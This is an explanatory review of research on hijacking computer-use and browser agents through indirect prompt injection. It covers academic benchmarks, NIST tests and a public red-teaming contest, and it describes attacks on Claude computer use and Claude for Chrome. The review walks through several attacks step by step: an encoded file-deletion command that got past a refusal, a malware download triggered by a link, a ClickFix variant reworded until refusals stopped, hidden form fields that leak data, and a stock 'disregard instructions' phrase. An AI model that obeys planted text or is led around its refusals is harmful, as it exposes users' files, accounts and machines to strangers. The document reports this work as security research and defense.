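# How launches of computer-use and browser agents shaped agent security research, 2024 to 2026

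## How computer-use and browser agents work and how they are hijacked

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer for a person by reading the screen and using the mouse, keyboard or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A browser agent does similar work, but only on web pages. Both run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent passes the model's output to software that clicks, types, makes purchases and sends messages, rather than just showing it to a reader as a chatbot does.

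AI companies began selling computer-use and browser agents widely in late 2024. Security researchers soon showed that a stranger could take control of one by planting instructions in a web page or an email that the agent would read. The launches may have caused all, some or none of this research. The close timing suggests that they caused it, but judging that requires some idea of how an agent works and where it is vulnerable.

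### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The user states a task once. Software around the model sends it the task and an observation of the current screen or page, and the model returns an action. The software carries out the action and sends back a new observation. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a step limit.

Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Computer use tool*, gives the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model returns a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 pixels down the screenshot, and asks for a new screenshot. The developer's program, not the model, performs the click, captures the screen and returns the image. The model can also return several actions in one batch. Because a single batch can complete a whole purchase or message, Anthropic advises developers who want a human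 to confirm important steps to place the check before each action.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the loop as a formula. Let *x* be the user's task, *o*ₜ the observation at step *t* and *a*ₜ the action. The agent A chooses each action from the whole history so far:

*a*ₜ = A(*h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}

A page the agent opened at step 2 can still affect what it does at step 20, as long as the page stays in the history.

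Some agents work from screenshots, while others read the page's text and structure or its accessibility tree, the outline of labels and buttons that browsers build for screen readers. The method affects which text an attacker can get the agent to read. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that reads only the page's structure can miss words inside an image, while an agent that works from screenshots will read them. An agent that reads the structure also picks up text that may sit in the page's code without being visible to human visitors. Agents that combine both methods do their jobs better, but an attacker can reach them through either images or hidden text.

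### Why the attacker's words can count as instructions

The history *h*ₜ holds both the user's request and whatever strangers wrote on the pages the agent visited. The software turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The formula separates *x* and *o*ₜ, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the model process both, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

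In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, before any of the products discussed here existed. When the injection makes an agent act for the attacker and against its user, it is usually called agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agent hijacking as the latest form of a very old security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

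Programmers can prevent older forms of injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers stop this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models allow no equivalent, because they only predict the "next token" and have no built-in separation between data and instructions. Developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to give it less weight, but neither method creates that separation inside the model. David C therefore thinks the problem may never be fully fixed. OpenAI, which sells these agents, similarly writes in *Continuously hardening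 ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Much useful work requires an agent to follow instructions it finds in a page, so it can't simply ignore them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the examples of learning to use an unfamiliar software interface from its documentation and following links that a page recommends. A form that requires the date in a certain format also contains an instruction. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

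Models often judge correctly, so a page can contain an injection that fails. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a stated test that reach the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues tested two browser agents, each with two different models, in a simulated online shop. Indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. The researchers had chosen their attack templates after pilot runs on other models, so these rates apply to selected attacks rather than to any hostile comment someone might leave under a product.

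Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. When NIST staff repeated five attack tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A later public contest, described in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, drew more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Success rates differed sharply between models, but participants hijacked every model at least once.

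### A hijacking, step by step

OpenAI offers a hypothetical case involving email, which runs through the loop as follows.

1. The attacker sends the user an email. Part of its text addresses the AI agent and directs it to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.
2. The user, who has not read the email, asks the agent to go through the unread messages and summarise the key points.
3. The agent opens the inbox and then each message. The attacker's text enters the history as part of an observation, next to the user's request.
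4. The model chooses its next action from that history. If it treats the text as something to summarise or report, the attack fails. If it treats the text as part of the job, it returns actions that find the documents, attach them to a new message and fill in the attacker's address.
5. The software carries out those actions. The mail service receives them from a logged-in account and sends the message.
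6. The agent may then return to the summary and finish it.

The last step makes the attack hard to notice because the user gets exactly what they asked for. Wang and colleagues call this outcome "stealthy parasitism". None of the steps requires a bug in the browser or the mail service.

Whether an agent follows planted text depends a good deal on how the text is worded. Shapira and colleagues had success with instructions disguised as help with the user's task, such as a notice that a page was out of date and that a better version was available elsewhere. This was easier when the user's request was open-ended, because the agent was planning its own steps and could add the planted one.

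To steal data this way, an attacker needs all three of the following conditions to hold: the attacker can get text in front of the agent, the agent can access private data, and the agent can send that data out. Email meets all three because anyone can write to the inbox, the inbox is full of private material, and the agent can send it out in a message. An agent can also send data out by posting a comment or visiting a web address with the stolen data written into it. Shapira and colleagues list several other attacks that require no login or private data, including making the agent abandon its task, trapping it in an endless loop and having it return a false summary.

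Indirect injection differs from the better-known jailbreak, in which the attacker is the chatbot's user, who words a request to get an answer that the maker trained the model to refuse. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the attacker in an indirect injection "never interacts with the model directly", and the user is usually the victim. *AgentSys* (2026) gives reasons to think indirect injection can do more harm: an innocent request can trigger it, the agent often has powerful tools, and one attacker can plant instructions in many pages and wait for many agents. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also helps less against indirect injection, because the injected request can look ordinary. Forwarding a document, for example, is harmful in this case only because the user never asked for it.

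### What a hijacked agent can reach

The damage depends largely on where the agent runs. Makers have used three main designs.

Some agents control a **virtual machine**, which is a separate computer simulated in software, or a container, which is a walled-off area within a real one. Claude's computer use began this way. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the customer supplies the computer and that Anthropic's demonstration ran a small Linux desktop in a container (Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*). A hijacker gets the files, programs and network connection inside, so Anthropic recommends minimal privileges and no sensitive data such as account logins. Many tasks need a password, though, so users have reason to add sensitive data, which weakens the protection.

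An agent that isn't isolated from the user's computer can expose local files to an attacker. Browser Use, an agent that Shapira and colleagues tested, opens a fresh browser on the user's own computer. The browser holds none of the user's logins, but the agent can still read local files. When asked only to summarise a web page, it followed instructions in a planted comment, opened a system file and submitted the contents to the researchers' server.

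Some agents work in a remote browser on the AI company's machines, away from the user's files and everyday browser. OpenAI's Operator worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users could take control of the remote browser to enter passwords themselves, and the system did not record what they typed. A hijacker who finds no logins there can delay the agent or corrupt its answer, but has little to steal. Once the user signs in to something, there is more to steal. In ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, cookies (the small files that keep a person logged in) can persist between visits, and users can connect accounts such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledges that a malicious page might get the agent to share private data from a connected account or to act on a site where the user has logged in.

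Some agents run in the user's own logged-in browser, either as an extension or as part of an agentic browser, which has an agent built in. Either way, the agent starts with the user's sessions, which authenticate its requests as the user's own (*The Agent Clicks Approve*, 2026), so a bank or mail service treats them as coming from its customer. The security firm Trail of Bits warns in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that without proper isolation, an attacker could compromise any data or service the browser can reach. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data, was not designed for such agents. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found that seven agentic browsers differ widely in how they let the agent interact with web content.

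Shapira and colleagues exploited this access in tests of Do Browser, a browser extension. In one test, a planted comment led the extension to join a video meeting with the user's camera and microphone on. In another, the extension uncovered an autofilled Facebook password and sent it to the researchers' server.

Letting an agent use the user's logins is the riskiest design but also the most convenient, because an agent without logins cannot answer mail or manage an account. OpenAI presents it as an advantage that Atlas uses the same "space, context, and data" as the user.

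### The launches

The main releases, in order:

- 22 October 2024: Claude computer use, in Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).
- 25 November 2024: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024).
- 23 January 2025: Operator, from OpenAI.
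- 9 July 2025: Comet, an agentic browser from the search company Perplexity, in limited release. It became free to everyone on 2 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited rollout*.
- 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent, from OpenAI.
- August 2025: Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.
- October 2025: ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's agentic browser.

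### Three ways the launches and the research might be related

Researchers may have described the attack before these products launched, and the products may have only given it new targets. If so, papers from before October 2024 should already contain the essential mechanism, and later work should mostly confirm it on commercial systems.

If the launches instead prompted the research, papers should appear soon after a release, name the product, and examine features that nobody could have tested earlier, such as how a particular browser handles the user's logins.

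It is also possible that better models caused both. A model that cannot find a button is useless as a product and of little use to an attacker, because a hijacked agent still has to carry out the attacker's task. Models were improving quickly at the time. On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a full desktop computer, Anthropic reported 14.9% for the new Claude working from screenshots, against 7.8% for the next-best system, and 22.0% when Claude had more steps. Three months later, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator and 72.4% for people. If this explanation is right, research on hijacking should also have grown around freely available agents unconnected to the big launches.

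All three can be true of different attacks. Publication dates and the systems that researchers chose to attack are better evidence than researchers' own statements about what was new. In June 2025 Shapira and colleagues described the manipulation of web agents through third-party content as unexplored, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits the general idea to Greshake and colleagues, among others, and cites separate work that had extended it to web-browsing agents.

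## What researchers had shown before October 2024

By October 2024, published papers had described many of the methods for hijacking the agents that companies were about to sell. Between February 2023 and September 2024, researchers hid instructions in web pages, emails and images, and got language models to act on them. They had no commercial computer-use agent to attack, so they used simulated offices, experimental web agents and chatbots that could open web pages.

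### Chatbots that could read web pages

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, first posted in February 2023 and later revised to cover GPT-4. They attacked two real products, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, along with several test applications. They had built the test applications before Bing Chat launched, as a guess at what companies would sell next. The main one was a chat program whose model could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up an address book and store notes. These tools returned prepared content and touched no real system.

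Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers added instructions to a web page as an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, and opened the page from their own computer so that no stranger would come across it. In one test, the chatbot's instructions were to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. It asked about plans for the next day, then about work. The researcher playing the user claimed to be a journalist and eventually gave a name. The chatbot then recommended a link to an exclusive online community. The link's address contained the name in scrambled form, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker.

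The paper sorts the possible harms into six classes:

- Information gathering, as in the journalist's case.
- Fraud. Bing Chat told the user about a gift card they had supposedly won, which they could claim by verifying their account.
- Malware. Bing Chat recommended malicious links. A test email program also forwarded an injected message to the contacts in its address book, so that the message spread like a computer worm.
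- Intrusion. One test application fetched new commands from the attacker's server. Another saved the injection in its notes and fell under its control again in a later session.
- Manipulated content. Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.
- Availability. Bing Chat worked through pointless background tasks and often timed out before answering.

Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates because they thought success was hard to measure in open-ended conversations, but they noted that their injections often worked on the first attempt. The Copilot attack was weaker and lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The paper is good evidence that these attacks were possible, but not of how often they would work.

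The researchers called their work on autonomous agents a first step. They left for later the questions of whether an injection could spread from one agent to another, survive in an agent's own plans, or deceive a second model set to supervise the first. They also warned of personal assistants that read email, access private data and send messages with no human involved. The tax-document case that OpenAI described in 2025 is nearly the same.

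Researchers next studied ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023 to connect it to outside services such as travel agencies. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 of them that summer. Each plugin came with one description for the user and another for the model. Once a user enabled the plugin, the model's description entered its context, where it could act as an instruction. The description for a plugin that wrote Amazon product listings contained an instruction to reply in English, and ChatGPT did so even when the user wrote in another language and wasn't using the plugin. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plugin for all travel questions, and ChatGPT did so although two rival travel plugins were also enabled.

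Iqbal and colleagues observed the mechanism of tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, although they mounted no attacks and the two companies may have meant no harm. The researchers also pointed out that developers hosted their own plugins and could change a description after OpenAI had approved it. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform.

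In February 2024, Wu, Wu and colleagues (*WIPI*, 2024) tested attacks through web pages on seven ChatGPT browsing plugins, eight custom versions of ChatGPT that could browse, and three agents that they built on open models. They copied four real pages, including a news page and a forum, and added instructions in type too small for a person to see. The browsing tools still read these instructions in the source code.

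A plain version of the attack often failed. The tools cut off long pages before reaching the planted text, or ChatGPT summarised the instructions as part of the article. Sometimes it asked the user for confirmation before following them. The researchers moved the text to the top of the page, repeated it, and included the confirmation in the page. ChatGPT did not check whether the confirmation came from the user. With these changes, the attack worked in 93.9% of attempts on the plugins, 90.9% on the custom versions and 100% on the open models.

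Those rates call for some caution because half of the ten planted instructions were harmless role-play requests, such as acting as a translator. In the main tests, the user also gave ChatGPT only a web address, so it had no other request to follow. When the user asked for a summary, the planted instructions worked 85.5% to 93% of the time on four of the plugins, compared with 93.5% to 100% without that request. The least successful of the ten instructions, which told ChatGPT to visit another website, worked 63% of the time on the plugins.

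### Measuring the risk in simulated offices

A browsing chatbot can mislead its user, but it has few ways to act. Two groups built simulated tests to see what a model would do if it could send email, move money or operate household devices.

*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), posted in March, combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, the user asks about a dentist's reviews, and a review contains an order to book an appointment. The test begins after the agent has looked up the reviews, when the researchers give it the result and check whether it next does what the attacker ordered. Stealing data takes two steps, because the agent must fetch the data and then email it out.

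GPT-4, set up as an agent by prompting alone, followed the attacker's instructions in 24% of cases. The rate rose to 47% when those instructions began with a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to use tools followed the attacker's instructions in only about 7% of cases, even with the phrase. Once the prompted GPT-4 had fetched private data, it almost always sent the data to the attacker.

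The design leaves out much of what a real agent does. The agent never chooses how to look something up, and the attacker's instruction makes up the whole text of the review. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) criticised these simplifications and offered a fuller simulation. It has four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Software tracks every message, booking and balance. The agent must plan how to complete 97 user tasks, some of which need up to 18 tool calls. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases.

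A fixed program scores each case by inspecting the accounts afterwards and checking, for example, whether money went to the attacker. The researchers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection might hijack the judge as well. They report how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

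| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| Command R+ | 25% | 25% | 1% |

An injection's success depended heavily on its wording. Against GPT-4o, a message posing as an important note from the user succeeded in 48% of cases, while three older wordings, one of them from InjecAgent, succeeded in 4% to 6%. Addressing GPT-4o by the wrong name cut the note's success rate by about half. A low success rate in such a test may mean only that the testers chose a weak attack.

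Debenedetti and colleagues also tested defences. The best cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5% by having the model choose its tools before it read any outside data, so an agent asked to summarise email would have no tool for sending it. This defence can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases, or when the agent learns what to do next only as it works. A separate classifier that looked for injections lowered the rate to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

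AgentDojo has no screen, mouse or images, since its agents call functions written for them. Each test also covers a single task. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that in a longer session, an injection could tell the agent to wait for a request that made the necessary tools available. AgentDojo also lacks third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, that includes such instructions and has longer tasks.

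AgentDojo has nonetheless remained in use. US government testers later extended it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of user and attacker tasks in the benchmark, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers.

### Experimental agents that clicked and typed

Academic researchers had meanwhile built agents that operated websites, and two papers attacked them shortly before the first big launch.

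*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues, June 2024) considered a dishonest seller on a shopping site who controls only one product picture on the page. The researchers altered the picture by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels per pixel, a common limit for changes that people are unlikely to notice. They tried to make the agent either treat something false about the product as true or drop the user's request and pursue a different goal, such as posting a comment.

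Many such agents used a small, freely available model to write captions for the pictures on a page, which the main model then read along with a screenshot. Because anyone could download the captioning model, an attacker could calculate which changes to the picture would produce a chosen caption. If *x* is the picture, *δ* the change, *z* the caption the attacker wants and *π* the captioning model, the attacker looks for

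max log *π*(*z* | *x* + *δ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ 16/256

The attacker finds the small change to a picture that makes a false caption most likely. The main model then receives that caption as ordinary text, so the attack on the picture becomes a text injection.

An attack through the captioning model planted a false belief in 75% of tests and changed the agent's goal in 57% when the agent ran on GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model. Without the captioning model, the attacker had to use other, public image models to craft a picture that might also fool GPT-4V. That worked in 21% of tests, or 43% when GPT-4V wrote its own captions. The researchers ran these tests only on tasks they had picked because the best agent could complete them. That agent completed only 17% of the full set of tasks.

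Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, object that image attacks have mostly targeted the model's output, which does not prove that an attacker controls what the browser does. This objection applies only partly to the 2024 work, because those researchers scored whole tasks on working copies of websites.

Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, went after personal data in September 2024. Their target was SeeAct, an experimental web agent, which they ran on saved copies of real sites at 177 steps where a user's details were needed. The attack, short for environmental injection attack, assumes that the attacker can change the site's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a contaminated software library. It works as follows:

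1. The attacker adds an invisible copy of a form field next to the real one, with a label presenting it as the right place for, say, the recipient's name.
2. SeeAct looks at a screenshot, which appears normal, and correctly decides to enter the name.
3. It then reads the page's code to find the field, and picks the copy.
4. It types the name. After a one-second pause, a script sends the name to the attacker and deletes the false field.
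5. SeeAct carries on with the user's task.

With GPT-4V, this succeeded in up to 70% of steps for the best combination of method and position. The same method averaged 38% across all positions. Stealing the user's entire request never worked with invisible text, because SeeAct decided what to type from the screenshot alone. Faintly visible text worked in up to 16% of steps. A standard malware scanner flagged none of the altered pages, and adding a warning about injections to the agent's prompt barely helped.

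The 70% figure is less alarming than it looks because, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who controls a site's code can already steal whatever people type into its forms. Only the theft of the full request was new, because the user gives that request to the agent and never types it into the page.

### What was known and what was missing

| Work | First posted | Target | Attack success rate |
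|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | February 2023 | Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot, test applications | Not measured |
| Iqbal and colleagues | September 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | No attacks mounted |
| Wu and colleagues, *WIPI* | February 2024 | ChatGPT with browsing, open models | 91% to 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues | March 2024 | Simulated tool use | 24% to 47% (prompted GPT-4) |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | June 2024 | Simulated office, Slack, travel and bank | 48% (GPT-4o) |
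| Wu and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* | June 2024 | Web agents on simulated sites | 21% to 75% (GPT-4V) |
| Liao and colleagues | September 2024 | SeeAct on saved copies of sites | Up to 70% for one detail, 16% for the full request |

By September 2024, these papers had shown that text invisible to people could steer a model, that an image could carry an attack, and that a hijacked agent could leak personal details and then finish its task. They had also shown that a tool's description could influence a model whether or not the user called on the tool.

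Two safeguards that companies later built into their agents, user confirmation and monitoring for attacks, had also appeared in some form. By February 2024, ChatGPT was asking users to confirm some instructions from web pages, and the WIPI attack had bypassed this safeguard. Greshake and colleagues had suggested using a second model to watch for attacks, and AgentDojo included a test of a ready-made detector. None of these researchers had tested a monitor that an AI company had built for its own agent and kept updating.

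The largest gap was that none of these papers tested an agent in a browser where a real user had signed in to mail, a bank and other accounts. EIA used invented personal details, which belonged to the task the agent was doing. AgentDojo came closest, with planted web pages that made an agent send phishing links to colleagues on Slack. But this was a simulation without a browser, so it could not show whether the barriers that browsers put between websites would stop a hijacked agent. The papers also did not test attacks on an agent that controlled a whole desktop.

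The research anticipated the basic attack, but much of it responded to earlier products. The plugin study began about three months after OpenAI introduced plugins, and WIPI used popular custom versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's store. Greshake and colleagues built their test applications before similar products were on the market, but they needed Bing Chat to show that the attack worked on a product people used.

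The two papers on web agents fit this pattern less well. They tested attacks on academic agents, so they didn't depend on any company launching a browser agent. They did depend on commercial models such as GPT-4V, which could read a screen well enough for the attacks to be worth testing. In the EIA tests, the smallest model got 10% of steps right when it wasn't under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 5% to 11% of the time on average. GPT-4V got 78% of steps right, and attacks on it succeeded 38% to 45% of the time. In AgentDojo, more capable models also tended to be easier to hijack, although Claude 3 Opus was both capable and hard to hijack.

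InjecAgent seems to contradict this, since the less capable Llama 2 70B followed 87% of the attacks there and GPT-4 only 24%. But its main figures leave out malformed replies, so botching the attacker's task doesn't make a weak model look safer. The other two tests count a botched attack as a failed one, which accounts for at least some of the apparent safety of weak models.

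## Anthropic: Claude computer use and Claude for Chrome

Anthropic released Claude computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024. Security researchers could now attack a commercial product that operated a whole desktop, and the first of them published a successful attack two days later.

### The October 2024 beta

The main new ability of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was finding the right place to click. Willison noted on launch day that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the position of a button in a screenshot, so they could not direct a mouse. Anthropic trained the new model to count how many pixels the cursor had to move. The model could also type and run shell commands.

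A developer could start Anthropic's computer use demonstration with one command. Willison had Claude search his website for pelicans, then compile programs and install missing software, but it failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle.

Anthropic put a red caution box in both the documentation and the demonstration, warning that Claude sometimes "will follow commands found in content", including text inside images, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. In its model card, which Willison (2024) quoted the next day, the company explained that it had trained the model on injection attempts to help it resist them. Anthropic still recommended isolating Claude, limiting it to a short list of permitted websites and having a person oversee sensitive tasks.

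Anthropic had therefore announced the weakness before any outsider demonstrated it, but outside researchers still had to find out how much work an attack took and how much damage it could do.

### The first attacks

The security firm HiddenLayer published its test on 24 October. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes a scenario in which a user asks Claude to open a PDF and follow its set-up instructions. An attacker has added a command to the PDF that would delete every file on the system. On the first try, Claude recognised the command as dangerous and stopped.

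Martin then encoded the command to hide its effect, included steps for decoding it, and added a note claiming that the computer was a virtual machine for security testing. This time Claude decoded the command, ran it and wiped the file system.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tried to get Claude to install malware. He set up a command-and-control server, which attackers use to direct infected computers, and prepared a program that would connect a machine to it. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog, describes the attack:

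1. The user has Claude open a web page.
2. The page contains one sentence, which asks the computer to download a linked file, labelled as a support tool, and launch it.
3. Claude clicks the link, and Firefox downloads the file.
4. Claude doesn't find the file in the downloads folder at first, so it runs a shell command to search for it.
5. It changes the file's permissions to make it executable, then runs it.
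6. The program connects to Rehberger's server and gives him control of the machine.

Rehberger had first tried to get Claude to fetch the file with a shell command, but Claude objected to the untrusted address. It did not object to clicking a link that had the same result. In both researchers' tests, Claude seems to have reacted to how dangerous an action looked and given too little weight to who was asking for it.

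Both researchers demonstrated their attacks on their own machines, and neither measured how often the attack worked. HiddenLayer also sells software to detect such attacks. But both attacks took little effort, and they worked on a model that Anthropic had trained to resist them.

Daniel Miessler, who writes the security newsletter Unsupervised Learning, at first doubted that Rehberger's demonstration was prompt injection. He argued on 25 October that computer use is designed to follow instructions, and the page contained an instruction to run a program. He compared this to an agent eating poison because someone told it to, which he considered obeying a dangerous order rather than prompt injection.

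Four days later, in Unsupervised Learning's *A Deep-dive on Prompt Injection* (2024), Miessler withdrew the objection. He had missed that the user only asked Claude to load the page. A user who asks for that expects ordinary browsing, and the instruction to run a program came from a stranger. He concluded that the test is who asked for an action and what that person expected to happen.

His original objection fits HiddenLayer's case better, because there the user did ask Claude to follow the document. But permission to follow a document's instructions covers only those that serve the user's request. The user wanted a working software environment, and deleting the whole system isn't part of setting one up.

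In May 2025 Rehberger presented another attack, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* adapts ClickFix, a fraud that criminals use on people. A web page shows a fake test of whether the visitor is human. Clicking its button copies a malicious command to the clipboard, and the visitor then sees instructions on the page to open a terminal, paste the command and press return. Rehberger used the same steps but added a picture of the terminal's icon so that Claude could find it on the screen.

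Claude sometimes refused, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it to leave human-verification tests to the user. Rehberger reworded the page as a test for computers and gave the button a more neutral label, and the refusals almost disappeared.

ClickFix depends on computer-use agents more than ZombAIs does. The agent has to leave the browser, open another program and paste something into it, which the page-reading chatbots of 2023 could not do. Rehberger took the deception from criminals who were already using it.

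### The US government's test

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its own test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used the AgentDojo simulations, where the model had been among the best at resisting hijacking.

The institute's staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo and gave the attacker three new kinds of goal, which NIST describes:

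- **Running the attacker's program.** The agent had a command line in a Linux container that stood in for the user's computer. The injection directed it to download and run a program from an untrusted address, which is also what Rehberger had achieved.
- **Stealing data in bulk.** One injection directed the agent to send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger.
- **Phishing.** The agent was to write a personal email to everyone the user had a meeting with, including a link to supposed meeting notes that an attacker could control.

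The testers often succeeded with all three. They also tested whether new attacks would work better. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded in 81%.

The testers wrote the new attacks using a random selection of the office tasks and measured success on office tasks they had set aside. The attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings. Their success therefore did not depend on the details of the tasks used to write them.

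The two rates differ because the existing attacks were written earlier, for other models, and were not adapted to the upgraded Sonnet, which resisted them much better than its predecessor did. A person attacking the new model can try a wording, see how it fails and change it. The 11% rate measures protection against attackers who reuse old material, while the 81% rate measures protection against those who have studied the target, as attackers with something to gain have every reason to do.

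An average can also hide which attacks matter most. NIST's staff compared five attack tasks. Running a malicious script was among the more successful, and it is also among the most harmful because it can enable further attacks. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded much less often, but the staff argued that it was still worth defending against because of its consequences.

The agent in this test used functions and a command line, without screenshots or a mouse, so the 81% attack success rate is for the model behind Claude computer use, not the product itself.

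Adaptive attacks have also defeated published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested several of them in October 2025, partly through a contest in which people wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks against ten models and five defences. An injection counted as successful only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

### The public competition

CAISI later worked with the UK institute, several AI companies and the security firm Gray Swan on the public contest that drew more than 250,000 attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Its authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among the 13 targets.

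The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 in which agents used tools, 15 in which they wrote code and 8 in which they operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Participants controlled one piece of text, such as an email or an advertisement on a page. They had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final reply from revealing the attack. In one scenario, they had to write a marketing email that made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

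Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with NIST's 81% because the two tests counted differently. The contest divided successes by all attempts, including drafts that participants tried but never submitted for judging. Successes made up about 3% of all attempts and about 13% of submissions.

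Opus 4.5 was also the hardest to hijack when measured by scenario. Participants found a successful attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable in computer-use scenarios, where 1.1% of attacks succeeded, than in tool-use scenarios, where 0.6% did. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, with rates of 16.2% and 8.9%, but every other model that could take part in both kinds of scenario did worse with tools.

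Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, so testers who collect their attacks from weak models will overestimate how safe a strong model is. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a false control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

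Attackers in the contest could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages they would seldom have in practice. But they had only one turn to trigger it, so the contest did not cover attacks that build up over a longer exchange.

Gray Swan has continued the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a separate bug bounty for attacks on production agents, which combine a model with the software that companies ship around it.

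### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's own logged-in browser. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers and published attack success rates in the announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*.

Anthropic tested 123 cases drawn from 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked the recipient to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene". Claude, which was processing the inbox, deleted the user's messages without asking. With the new defences, it identified the email as likely phishing and left the messages alone.

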